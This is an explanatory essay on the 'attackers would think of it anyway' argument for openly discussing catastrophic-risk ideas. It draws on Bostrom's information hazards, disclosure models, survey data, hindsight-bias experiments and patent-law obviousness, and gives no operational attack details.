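# Would attackers think of it anyway? The case for openly discussing obvious catastrophic possibilities, and the replies to it

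## What does the argument claim?

People who study catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics or large-scale terrorism, regularly have to decide whether to discuss in public how someone could deliberately cause a catastrophe. Discussion helps others prepare, but it may also tell an attacker something useful. A common defence of discussing such an idea is that it is so obvious that any attacker serious enough to carry it out would have thought of it unaided, and that talking about it therefore adds little danger.

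The journalist Andy Bowers gave a short version of this defence in *A Dangerous Loophole in Airport Security*, a 2005 article for the online magazine Slate. He wrote that the loophole had occurred to him without effort, and that if he could find it, "any terrorist worth his AK-47 realized it a long time ago". He expected angry readers to ask why he was handing terrorists a blueprint. He answered that terrorists were competent enough to manage without his help, and that the authorities could easily fix the problem.

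Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, calls this "a familiar defense" and collects other examples. Marvin Cetron, a futurist who has published lists of possible terrorist plots, said he no longer worried about giving anyone ideas: "They will think of any attack we can". In 2000, the columnist Colbert King published a detailed scenario for an attack on a Washington landmark and suggested that the target was surely on terrorists' lists already. Boyd replies that the attack may not have occurred to any terrorist before King described it. A large part of the difficulty is that neither King nor Boyd could check whether terrorists had already thought of it.

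### Ideas, data and attention

Most of the vocabulary for this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom catalogued the ways in which information can do harm but left open how those harms compare with the benefits. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, an explainer of Bostrom's terms, adds that the harm may never happen. So a person can agree that an idea is an information hazard and still think it right to discuss it. Those who call an idea obvious are usually claiming that the hazard is small, and they need not deny that it exists.

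Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and three of his six forms matter here:

- A **data hazard** lies in specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a weapon.
- An **idea hazard** lies in a general idea that creates risk even without the detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A well-prepared developer may need no more guidance than that, since he can work out the rest. Sometimes a mere demonstration that the thing is possible will help him.
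- An **attention hazard** arises when someone points to an idea or a piece of data and thereby raises the danger, even though the information is already public.

Attention hazards arise because an attacker has countless ways of doing harm and must find out which would serve him best. Anyone who singles out the most potent ones shortens that search. Bostrom infers that the better defenders become at concentrating on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary.

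One reason to treat a general idea separately from technical data is that different people need them. A legislator deciding whether to fund a defence must know what kind of attack it is meant to stop but does not need a laboratory protocol, while an attacker needs both. A speaker can therefore publish the idea, withhold the data, and still achieve much of the public benefit. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from 2013 in which researchers took roughly this approach, reporting what they took to be a new type of a dangerous toxin but withholding its genetic sequence.

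Ideas and technical details also take different kinds of work to obtain. People with enough training, equipment and time can usually work out the technical details. An idea may come in a moment, or it may never come, even to a highly trained person. Boyd recounts an American government experiment from 1964 in which officials recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design a bomb from the open literature alone. Their final design was judged workable, to the dismay of many officials. The physicists were given the idea as their assignment and supplied the data themselves. The experiment therefore supports Bostrom's remark about the well-prepared developer, but it isn't evidence that people like them would have thought of the idea on their own.

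### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. An attacker who is able to carry out a catastrophic attack is also able, and motivated, to search for ways of doing so.
2. The idea under discussion is obvious: a person can reach it with little effort and without privileged information.
3. So any attacker who could act on the idea already has it, or soon will (from 1 and 2).
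4. Discussing an idea adds danger only if it gives attackers an idea that they would otherwise lack.
5. So discussing this idea openly adds little danger (from 3 and 4).
6. Open discussion helps people to prepare, by raising awareness and money and by bringing more experts to the problem.
7. So open discussion of this idea does more good than harm (from 5 and 6).

Step 3 is a claim about counterfactual availability, meaning how likely attackers are to have the idea, and how soon, if the speaker keeps quiet. For the argument to hold, the marginal hazard (the expected harm with the disclosure minus the expected harm without it) must be smaller than the benefit in step 6, but attackers don't have to be certain to have the idea. "Little danger" therefore means little compared with that benefit, and for a catastrophe that could kill millions, even a slight increase in probability may outweigh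 a modest gain in awareness.

Premises 1 and 4 assume more than they seem to. Premise 1 links the ability to carry out an attack with the ability to invent one, but a person can have one without the other. Premise 4 assumes that an attacker who already has an idea gains nothing from hearing it again. Bostrom denies this in his account of attention hazards.

### Three claims that people run together

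People who say that attackers would "have it anyway" may mean that the idea is already public, that a capable attacker would think of it, or that someone else will soon publish it. Any of these could support step 5, but each requires different evidence.

Anyone can check the written record to test the claim that an idea is already public. Bruce Alberts, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, relied on this claim in 2005 when he defended a journal article that a health official had asked the journal to hold. He said that everything in it that terrorists could use was a simple Google search away. Boyd calls this defence spurious. He argues that conceiving the attack is an important part of any plot, and that someone who gathers scattered, mundane facts can produce something highly sensitive. The claim is strongest when the assembled idea already has a wide audience, and much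 weaker when its parts are in separate places and nobody has yet had a reason to look at them together.

Bowers, Cetron and King all rely on the claim that a capable attacker would think of the idea. This is a claim about how people the speaker has never met think. A literature search cannot settle it, because attackers seldom publish, and an idea missing from every journal may still be in a weapons programme's files. Speakers usually offer as evidence that they found the idea easy to think of themselves.

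The prediction that someone else will soon publish an idea concerns other speakers and timing, and it fits poorly with the claim that attackers already have the idea. If they did, it would hardly matter who published first or when. Anyone who defends publishing on the grounds that others will do it anyway concedes that publication will tell some attacker something. This defense shows at most that silence would delay the harm a little. Delay can be worthwhile, especially if defenders use the time. Whether expected disclosure by others excuses one's own is an ethical question that cannot be settled by showing that the idea is obvious.

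People can easily slip from one of these claims to another in a dispute. A speaker says the idea is all over the internet. A critic points out that only fragments of it are, and the speaker answers that any competent attacker would put them together. That may be true, but the speaker has switched from a claim he could document to one he cannot.

### The fuller case for open discussion, and the reply

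In the study of existential risks (those that threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation), some defenders of openness have turned the argument into a general policy of discussing strategic ideas in public and withholding dangerous technical data. The policy depends on further claims, and each has drawn a reply.

Defenders of the argument use a rule of thumb that if a person without technical training reaches an idea in a single day, the idea is probably obvious to people with the training, who probably regard it as trivial or unthreatening. They also claim that a dedicated adversary, such as the secret service of a rogue state, could already produce any really powerful hazard that a layman could produce with only an encyclopedia. They allow an exception for people with access to unusual information.

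This rule has some merit where the adversary really is a secret service, but an idea that is obvious to experts may not be obvious to other attackers. Lewis and colleagues argue that defenders can share easily found hazards widely if they expect a few highly sophisticated bad actors, because those actors probably know the hazards already or will rediscover them. If defenders expect many unsophisticated actors, publicising even an easily found idea is risky, because many of those actors would not think of it on their own.

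Which of these situations holds depends partly on what the attack requires. Lewis and colleagues observe that only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, whatever others know, while a single person could exploit a flaw in banking software. In the nuclear case, everyone who could use the idea is also well placed to have it, so premise 1 looks sound. In the software case, far more people could use the idea than would find it. The rule of thumb also treats the layman as typical, and someone who spends his days looking for ways civilisation might end is not. An idea that takes him a day may take someone else years. Another problem with the rule is that experts who regard the idea as unthreatening may never have pursued it, and a public warning could change their minds.

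The boldest further claim is that so much dangerous information is already public that one more item can hardly make matters worse, and that an item resembling a published one adds even less. The genomes of pandemic influenza viruses, for example, are in the open literature. Scientists outside the existential-risk community have reasoned this way too. According to Boyd, a worrying Australian experiment on a mouse virus was published in 2001 partly because so much dangerous information was already available that one more article seemed inconsequential.

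Critics answer that the world is nowhere near saturated. A genome is not a weapon, and Lewis and colleagues note that past state programmes struggled to distribute even highly lethal toxins. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. Each piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous. The number of public pieces is therefore a poor measure of saturation, which would require the hard ones to be public too. Wrongly believing that the world is saturated is also worse than the opposite mistake, because people who publish on that belief help to saturate it.

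A separate argument for distinguishing strategic ideas from technical data is that defenders need a complete list of serious risks, because they have to guard against all of them, while an attacker needs technical knowledge about only one. A public list without technical detail should therefore help defenders far more than attackers.

That argument is good when the detail is the hard part. Sometimes, though, the hard part is seeing that a thing could be misused at all, and the later steps are comparatively routine. Most of the danger then lies in the general idea, so a policy of publishing ideas while guarding data releases the more dangerous part. Lewis and colleagues allow for this when they say that the hardest piece of the puzzle may be a broadly applicable innovation rather than an experimental result. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, who classify the ways sharing biological information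 can do harm, give bad actors' acquisition of "bad conceptual ideas" its own category. As in Bostrom's search problem, a list can also help an attacker who needs only one item, because it lets him choose the best one.

Defenders of the policy sum up the value of a public statement in a formula:

$$V = \Delta I - \Delta I_H$$

Here $\Delta I$ is the increase in humanity's probability of survival from better preparedness, and $\Delta I_H$ is the increase in the probability of catastrophe from bad actors learning the idea. Both terms are changes in the probability of survival or extinction, so one can be subtracted from the other, and the speaker should go ahead when $V$ is positive. Almost everyone on the cautious side accepts weighing the two, and the disagreement is over their values. The rule of thumb about a layman's day and the saturation claim are both reasons to set $\Delta I_H$ close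 to zero, but if both are wrong, the formula does not help estimate it.

The formula also compares a public statement only with silence, but a speaker can often warn just the officials and scientists who are able to reduce the risk. If a private warning would secure most of $\Delta I$, the fair comparison is between the preparedness that a public statement would add to that warning and all of the extra danger it would create. Critics think the added preparedness is usually small in biology, where the people who matter are few and easy to identify. Defenders can answer that a small circle leaves out people with useful ideas, and that a visible attempt at secrecy shows an adversary where to look. Bostrom agrees that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

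### Three replies to test

Much of this dispute is about facts. The objections to the argument can be grouped into three replies, each against a different premise.

The reply from hindsight is an objection to premise 2, that the idea is obvious. People judge obviousness after they have had the idea, when it is hard to remember or imagine not having it. Bowers's feeling that anyone would notice the loophole may come from having already noticed it.

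Critics dispute premise 1, that capable attackers are also good at searching for ways to attack. They reply that many attackers are unimaginative and copy what has worked or what they have heard about. Such attackers may have the means to carry out a plan they would never have devised.

The reply from endorsement concerns premise 4, that discussion adds danger only by supplying a missing idea. An attacker may have had the idea and dropped it because he doubted that it would work, or it may be one of fifty ideas, too many for him to try. An expert's word that it would work is then useful to him even though he already had the idea. Bowers's article included such an endorsement. Bowers had taken his theory to an airport security expert, who was fairly sure the method would work but asked not to be named because he did not want to be on record saying that a way of defeating security might work.

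## How much danger does a disclosure add?

Each of the three replies gives a reason to think that discussing an obvious idea adds some danger. Whether it adds enough to matter depends on how many potential attackers there are, how many of them lack the idea, and what they could do with it. People who defend the argument are usually thinking of the most capable attackers, and a simple calculation shows why that can mislead them.

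### Adding up the attackers

Suppose that potential attackers fall into a few types. For each type, let $n$ be the number of actors and $p$ the probability that any one of them comes to hold the idea if the speaker keeps quiet. Let $p'$ be the same probability if the speaker discloses the idea, and $s$ the probability that an actor who holds it carries it through. The expected number of extra successful attacks is then

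$$\sum_i n_i\,(p'_i - p_i)\,s_i$$

The marginal hazard is this number multiplied by the harm one attack does, provided that every type of attacker would do equal harm and defences don't change. The figures in this table are invented and only show how the calculation works.

| Type of attacker | Number | Chance of holding the idea, silence | Chance of holding the idea, disclosure | Chance of carrying it through | Expected attacks added |
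|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State programmes | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.012 |
| Organised groups | 20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Lone actors | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.008 |
| Total | | | | | 0.14 |

With these figures, about one disclosure in seven leads to an extra attack. About 86% of the added danger comes from the organised groups, whose chance of holding the idea doubles and who have some ability to act on it. A defender of the argument could fairly say that the state programmes would almost certainly have had the idea anyway, and they add only 0.012 to the total.

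The states are still the greater threat in this example. If the speaker keeps quiet, the same figures give 0.71 expected attacks, and the states account for 83% of them. The argument may appeal to people partly because, when they picture a serious attacker, they picture the one most likely to succeed, and that attacker has the least to learn from a disclosure.

The total depends heavily on the chance that the organised groups already hold the idea, which nobody can observe. If that chance were 0.55, these groups would add only 0.02 and the total would fall to 0.04. Calling an idea obvious, in the sense the argument needs, means claiming that $p$ is close to $p'$ for every type of attacker that could use it.

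Lone actors add very little here because so few of them could carry out the attack. If their success rate rises tenfold, to 0.001, their contribution rises to 0.08 and the total to 0.212, even though the idea is just as obvious as before. Cheaper equipment could cause such a rise. Lewis and colleagues advise judging a hazard by likely future trends as well as present conditions, because a technique an attack relies on may soon become much cheaper.

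The example also quantifies their distinction between a few sophisticated attackers and many unsophisticated ones. At the original success rate, the thousand lone actors add less danger than the two states, and they add more only if their success rate exceeds 0.00015. So a large population of unimaginative attackers is a reason for silence only if some of them could use the idea. Lewis and colleagues accept this when they write that the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it but harmless if a would-be bioterrorist does.

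The sum holds $s$ fixed, so it leaves out the effect of an expert's endorsement. If that endorsement raised the states' chance of carrying the attack through from 0.3 to 0.33, their contribution to the sum would rise from 0.012 to 0.072. A small change in the strongest attackers' confidence can therefore matter more than whether they already knew of the attack.

### Able to use an idea but not to find it

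Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain more fully what determines these probabilities. They asked whether AI researchers should publish work that others could misuse, but they built their framework to compare fields such as computer security, biology and nuclear engineering.

Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual availability "counterfactual possession" and trace three routes to it. An attacker may discover the knowledge independently, which depends on how expertise and resources are spread between those who would misuse it and those who would not. An attacker may also learn it from other attackers, so that one discovery serves many. Finally, someone else may publish it, though Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher should leave this route out of the decision. In the invented example these routes determine $p$. Because attackers may share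 knowledge, an estimate for one group depends on which other groups it is in contact with. An unimaginative organisation in contact with an inventive one may be almost as likely to hold the idea.

Attackers must also be able to absorb and apply what they read. They have to find the publication and understand it, which depends partly on how and where the author presents it. To apply it, they may need anything from no further resources to a large investment in equipment and complementary skills. Shevlane and Dafoe add that knowledge meant for defence can sometimes help attackers, as when the design of a detector helps someone evade it.

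Together, these conditions imply that publication most helps attackers of intermediate capability, who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". The organised groups in the example are in this zone.

The width of the zone depends on what is disclosed. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could make a discovery, almost nobody would find it independently, so publishing it helps even very capable attackers. A ready-made tool that a novice can use extends the zone down to unskilled attackers. The zone is widest for an idea that is hard to think of and easy to use, and nearly empty for one that is easy to think of but takes a state's resources to carry out.

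Shevlane and Dafoe place attackers on a single scale of capability, and in their diagram any attacker with enough capability also makes the discovery. They therefore assume the doubtful part of premise 1. A well-equipped organisation that would never have devised the plan gains a great deal from a disclosure, even though it is near the top of the scale. Shevlane and Dafoe come close to this point when they discuss software that generates text. They write that many actors may be able to rebuild a system from a research paper, while very few outside the field could have had the paper's original insights. They also warn against judging a disclosure only by its effect on the most capable actors, since states are the hardest to influence and many other actors have less talent and computing power.

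*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study of software vulnerabilities, compared attacks on flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack. Shevlane and Dafoe consider counterfactual possession likely in software, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries. But if attackers had generally known about the flaws already, full disclosure should have made little difference. The result applies only loosely to general ideas, because a published software flaw may come with much of what an attacker needs. The rise in attacks also does not show that disclosure did net harm, since disclosure may have led people to repair their systems.

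### What defenders do with the same information

The calculation so far has held defences fixed, which biases it against open discussion. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, the political scientists Shapiro and Siegel (2010) modelled both attackers and defenders to work out when a government should release information that terrorists might use. They distinguished three kinds of information. Organisational information is about how terrorist groups operate. General information, such as data on a communications network, can help either side discover weaknesses that neither yet knows about. Target-specific information reveals a weakness that the government knows about and terrorists may not.

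For general information they describe a race. The government decides at the outset how much to release, and then both sides search a fixed set of $N$ targets, a few of them much more valuable to attack than the rest. More information speeds up both searches. In each period the attackers either pay a cost $C$ to look at more targets or attack the best one they have seen. The *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* (2008) gives the attackers' expected payoff from attacking in period $t$, which in simplified notation is

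$$\left(1 - \frac{k_G\,t}{N}\right)\left[L_1 - q(t)\,(L_1 - L_2)\right] - C\,t$$

The first bracket is the probability that the government, which finds $k_G$ targets in each period, has not yet found the one under attack. The second is the value of a successful attack, which is $L_1$ for a valuable target and $L_2$ for a lesser one. Here $q(t)$ is the probability that the attackers have seen only lesser targets so far. Waiting improves the attackers' choice of target but gives the government more time to find it. If the government finds five of a hundred targets in each period, an attacker who waits ten periods has a 50% chance of choosing a target the government has already protected.

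The result depends on the relative speed of the two searches. The faster the government turns information into discovered weaknesses relative to the attackers, the wider the range of conditions in which it should release some. If it is fast enough, the attackers do best to skip searching and strike whatever they already know about, which is less likely to be valuable. If the attackers are much faster, any release is harmful. Shapiro and Siegel think this is very unlikely, because a small clandestine group has far fewer analysts than a whole society.

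An attack idea that a speaker already has in mind is closer to target-specific information, and for this the model gives a simple rule. Let $P$ be the probability that the attackers already know of the weakness, and suppose that disclosure makes them certain to know. Let an attack succeed with probability $\delta_0$ if the government stays silent and $\delta_1$ if it discloses, $\delta_1$ being lower because more people work on the defence. Leaving aside political costs, the government should disclose when

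$$P > \frac{\delta_1}{\delta_0}$$

If openness would halve the attackers' chance of success, the government should disclose whenever the attackers are more likely than not to know already. If openness would barely help the defence, it should disclose only when they are almost certain to know. So the claim that attackers would have the idea anyway can justify disclosure only together with a claim about how much defenders will do. Shapiro and Siegel add that the government should expect little public blame if an attack follows, and they suggest judging $P$ by whether a casual observer could see the weakness. Anyone can see hazardous chemicals travelling by rail through a city, but it would take substantial research to discover that airport detectors routinely missed some class of explosive.

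By the same reasoning, how far disclosure must reduce attackers' success to offset the danger it adds in the invented example depends heavily on which attackers the speaker has in mind. The required reduction is 2% for the state programmes, 50% for the organised groups and 80% for the lone actors. A defence that worked equally well against everyone would need to cut success by only about 16%, because the states account for most of the danger. If the states could get round the defence, it would have to cut the other attackers' success by 56%.

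Smith, Mansfield and Klaiber (2010), in *Do Citizens Want the Truth about Terrorist Threats Regardless of the Consequences?*, point out that Shapiro and Siegel group all terrorists into a single player. The model therefore has only one $P$, and a policymaker who sets it with a sophisticated organisation in mind will get the wrong answer for all other terrorists. Smith and colleagues also observe that the formal model leaves out the advantage of having many analysts, which much of the case for openness depends on. Shapiro and Siegel argue for that advantage separately, in words, while the mathematics takes the two search speeds as inputs.

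The search model also assumes that a target is perfectly safe if the government has found it and defenceless otherwise, which matters a good deal for catastrophic risks. Perfect safety is a tolerable simplification for some software flaws, because programmers can often write a fix in weeks and distribute it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe give examples where it fails. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in master-key locks, though he knew of no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the systems. Publishing uranium-enrichment research in the 1960s would have helped countries to build nuclear weapons without giving anyone much protection against them. Where no good defence exists, $\delta_1$ is close to $\delta_0$, and even a high chance that attackers already know may not justify disclosure.

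Smith and colleagues criticize the model for leaving out what citizens want. In their survey of 1,901 residents of large American cities, 83% of those asked about an attack on an airliner wanted the government to disclose it, even at some risk of severe damage to the industry. For two foiled plots, only 23% and 24% wanted disclosure. But the airliner question was whether officials should give the public a false cause for a crash, while the other two were only about withholding details of arrests. The difference may reflect a dislike of being lied to, and it is weak evidence of whether people want attack ideas published.

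### What officials believed

Shapiro and Siegel also surveyed American homeland security officials, to check whether secrecy had grown because officials had concluded that it helped. They wrote to 510 alumni of a security programme at the Naval Postgraduate School, and 186 replied. Of these, 67% said the use of labels restricting unclassified information had increased since 2000, but 60% thought the changes in information control had left society no safer or made it less safe.

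In the model, more defensive resources and better-informed terrorists both favour disclosure. Nearly all the officials (97%) believed that resources had increased, and 79% believed that terrorist organisations knew more about potential American targets than they had in 2000. In addition, 91% thought that independent analysis might reduce a weakness and said that this would carry some weight in their decisions. Given these beliefs, the officials should have favoured more openness. Shapiro and Siegel conclude that officials either do not reason in this way or give more weight to blame, since 53% thought a political backlash very likely if terrorists attacked a weakness that officials had revealed.

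This is evidence of how officials think, but it gives little support to the claim that attackers would think of an idea anyway. The 79% figure reflects officials' impressions in the years after a major attack, and it concerns knowledge of targets more than the ability to invent a method. One official described an ongoing disagreement between colleagues who feared "we will give terrorists ideas" and others who assumed that terrorists probably had the same ideas already. The survey did not cover the reasons for either belief.

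### How much time silence buys

The calculation treats attackers as either having an idea or not, but an attacker who lacks it today may find it next year. Suppose that attackers of some type would find an idea on their own at a constant rate of $r$ a year. The average wait is then $1/r$ years, so a disclosure brings the discovery forward by an average of two years if $r$ is 0.5 and twenty years if $r$ is 0.05.

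Whether two years is a long time depends on how long the defences take. Suppose a private warning to the right people would produce a defence in $D$ years. The danger lies in the period when attackers have the idea and the defence is not ready, and the expected length of that period is

$$D - \frac{1 - e^{-rD}}{r}$$

If $D$ is five years and $r$ is 0.5, a private warning leaves attackers able to exploit the weakness for an average of 3.2 years. Suppose a public disclosure would bring in more people and produce the defence in three years. Attackers would have the idea for all three years, so disclosure is only slightly better. If $r$ is 0.05, the average after a private warning falls to 0.6 years, but after a public disclosure it is still three. In this example, getting the defence two years sooner justifies publicizing an idea that attackers would readily find, but not an obscure one.

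The comparison changes if silence means that nobody starts work on a defence. In that case silence only postpones the danger, possibly until the attack has become easier, because the gap begins whenever attackers find the idea and is just as long as before. Anyone who stays silent therefore needs a way to get defenders to use the delay.

The assumption of a constant rate is convenient but probably wrong. It implies that an idea nobody has used for thirty years is as likely to occur to someone this year as it was in the first year. A long absence is some evidence that $r$ is low, but the evidence is weak because attackers may have had the idea and kept quiet or rejected it. Studies of independent rediscovery estimate $r$ for certain kinds of finding, but those estimates don't apply directly to an idea that only attackers would want.

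### If it is obvious to attackers, is it obvious to defenders?

Calling an idea obvious appears to undermine both the case for discussing it and the case against. If any competent attacker would think of it, any competent defender should too, and the public warning is redundant. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework allows for this. They ask whether defenders, as well as attackers, would have had the knowledge anyway, and they note that there is no point in warning people about a technology that has only a single obvious misuse. In the seven-step argument, the obviousness in premise 2 therefore reduces the benefit in premise 6.

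The usual reply is that even when some people already know of a danger, those who must act on it may not. Stephen Flynn, a security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave a well-known example in testimony to Congress, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Resilient Homeland* (2008). On 11 September 2001, passengers on three hijacked airliners had no reason to expect anything but a conventional hijacking, for which the standard advice was to sit quietly and leave matters to negotiators. Those on the fourth, United 93, learned from phone calls to friends and relatives that the hijackers meant to use the plane as a missile. They charged the cockpit, and the plane crashed well short of its probable target in Washington. According to Flynn, parts of the American government had already known that terrorists intended to use aircraft in this way, but senior officials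 had never thought to tell the public.

So the attackers and some officials had the idea, but the only people in a position to stop the attack did not. These hijackers would have learned nothing new from an earlier public warning. Other groups might have, and Flynn does not discuss that risk.

Flynn's example of United 93 is weaker evidence for general warnings than he suggests. The passengers learned that other hijackers had crashed planes that morning, and news of an attack in progress is far more compelling than a warning that one is possible. He says that nobody can know whether the passengers on the other planes would have fought back if the government had been open about the risk. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A Different View of Homeland Security Information*, observed that views like his don't specify exactly when revealing a weakness makes people safer.

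The legal scholar Peter Swire argues in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that disclosure helps defenders more when they are numerous, when nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and when no authority can order them to protect themselves. Airline passengers meet all three conditions. A private warning would probably serve vaccine makers as well as a public one, because they meet none of the conditions.

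Shapiro and Siegel describe defenders who were ignorant for more ordinary reasons. Outside analysts used published performance figures to show how terrorists could get past an American fingerprint system at the border, and how to close the gap. The system's managers had never considered that this could happen. In other cases the responsible people knew of the danger and did nothing, because protection would cost them money and most of the harm would fall on others. The American power industry became serious about stockpiling spare components only after many articles had drawn attention to the shortage. In such cases a public warning can be useful even if every defender already knows of the danger, because it puts pressure on them to act.

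These replies show that a warning can still be useful, but they make it harder to call the idea obvious. Anyone who says that attackers have an idea and defenders lack it must explain the difference. One industry official in Shapiro and Siegel's survey explained it by saying that criminals and terrorists will normally find the information, while agencies short of resources will not be so diligent. That is plausible for a state programme or a well-funded organisation with people assigned to the search, but much less so for small groups and lone actors who have no more time, money or training than the agencies do. Like a busy official, they can miss an idea because they never had occasion to look for it.

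## Can anyone tell in advance that an idea is obvious?

Speakers usually estimate how likely attackers are to have an idea by how obvious it seems to them, when they already know it themselves. Psychologists have spent about fifty years testing how well people who know something can judge what they or others would have thought without knowing it.

### Hindsight

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the first experiments for his doctoral dissertation. Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the 1975 paper, describes three of them. In the first, students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account, while others were also told which outcome had occurred. Most of the second group were told a false outcome,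 because Fischhoff gave each of the four outcomes to a different set of students. All the students then estimated from the account how likely each outcome had been.

Students who did not know how the war ended put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, the reported outcome seemed more likely to those who had read it. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The reported outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered, and those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from early defeats.

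The other two experiments more closely resemble the situation of someone who calls an idea obvious. Fischhoff told 80 new students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, which is what a speaker attempts when saying "I would have thought of this anyway." The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of students elsewhere who did not know the outcome, which is what a speaker attempts when saying "others would have too," and the gain was 8.7 points. The students could not set the knowledge aside in either task.

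Memory is not much help either. Fischhoff describes another study in which, just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events. Months later, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A researcher who remembers that an idea came to him at once may be similarly mistaken.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the second experiment and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failure, from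 2024, had a similar design and reported its result in almost the same words, so the two may not be independent. Many other experiments support the existence of the bias. One from 1977 found that people who had learned the result of a scientific study thought it more likely to recur, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication with 608 participants. But the size of the effect clearly varies, so subtracting Fischhoff's 10.8 points from an estimate of obviousness would not reliably correct it for hindsight.

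His students also had an easier task than an attacker, because they only had to weigh four printed outcomes and an attacker has no such list. The experiments therefore measure how knowledge distorts judgements of likelihood, not how often people would have thought of the answer themselves. They also don't show that an idea which feels obvious is really obscure, since it may feel obvious because it is.

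### The curse of knowledge

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested whether people do better when they have money at stake or can learn from their mistakes. They had 51 business students predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from investment reports that ended in 1979. Other students saw the same reports with the true 1980 figure filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. They earned money for each guess within 10% of it.

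Camerer and colleagues measured the error with a simple model:

$$\text{guess} = w \times \text{(what I know)} + (1-w) \times \text{(what they thought)}$$

A $w$ of zero means the informed person has ignored the extra knowledge, and a $w$ of one means he assumes that everyone else has it. Students guessing alone were biased towards what they knew, and the 13 who learned the right answer after each guess did no better than the 19 who didn't. In a further test, two groups of nine traded assets that paid out the earlier group's average prediction, so anyone who overrated that group's foresight could lose money. Trading cut the bias by about half.

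One of the eight companies, Diamond Shamrock, illustrates how the error may arise. Its report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced earnings in 1979 by about 30 cents a share and would probably matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. Someone who knows about the rise may think any careful reader would have predicted it from that remark, even though it is just one of many remarks to a reader who doesn't know.

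The same model applies loosely to an attack idea. Suppose a fifth of the relevant attackers hold the idea, and the speaker has a $w$ of 0.5 because he finds it hard to imagine not holding it. He will estimate the share at $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2$, or 60%. If openness would halve the attackers' chance of success, Shapiro and Siegel's rule supports disclosure at 60% but not at the true figure of 20%. The 0.5 is invented, and a share of attackers is a different sort of quantity from a company's earnings. But there is little reason to expect a researcher on catastrophic risks to do better than the students, since he almost never finds out what attackers had thought of and loses no money if he is wrong.

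### What patent law has learned about obviousness

Courts have long faced almost the same question in patent cases. An inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field at the time of the application. Judges and jurors must therefore look at an invention they already understand and decide whether a competent person who hadn't seen it would have come up with it.

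The legal scholar Gregory Mandel tested how well people judge whether an idea is obvious. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, reports that hindsight distorted decisions about patents more than it distorted other legal judgements. According to a patent lawyer's summary of the study, *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (Zura, 2006), Mandel told some mock jurors about fictitious inventions and told others only about the problems the inventions were meant to solve. Jurors who didn't know the invention were much more likely to say that a solution would not have been obvious. Those who knew it and called it obvious were also more confident in their judgement than those who didn't know it.

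Zura gives figures from a follow-up study that Mandel ran for a case then before the US Supreme Court. In that study, 49% of participants called a solution obvious in foresight, and 85% did in hindsight. If the same were true of attack ideas, a speaker's feeling that an idea was obvious would be weak evidence that it was, because many ideas that people consider non-obvious beforehand would feel obvious afterwards.

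Mandel also warned jurors to beware of hindsight, using instructions based on those that real courts give, but the warning made no noticeable difference. Zura adds that jurors deliberating together did no better than individuals, judges were as susceptible as jurors, and patent examiners were only slightly better. A researcher who has read about hindsight bias and asked a few informed colleagues whether an idea is obvious has probably not corrected for the bias.

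Technical expertise may not solve the problem either. In *A Nonobvious Comparison*, Mandel (2016) compared decisions about obviousness at the US patent office and in the federal courts. Decision-makers in similar positions disagreed strikingly often. He found no evidence that those with technical training were better at judging what an ordinary practitioner would find obvious, though they may have been slightly less prone to hindsight bias.

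Other lawyers think the fear of hindsight has gone too far. *Not So Obvious After All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012) argues that how things turned out is often real information. If an inventor expected a problem to be hard and it proved easy, that is a good reason to call it easy. Similarly, a researcher who found an attack idea in ten minutes has learned something about how hard it is to think of.

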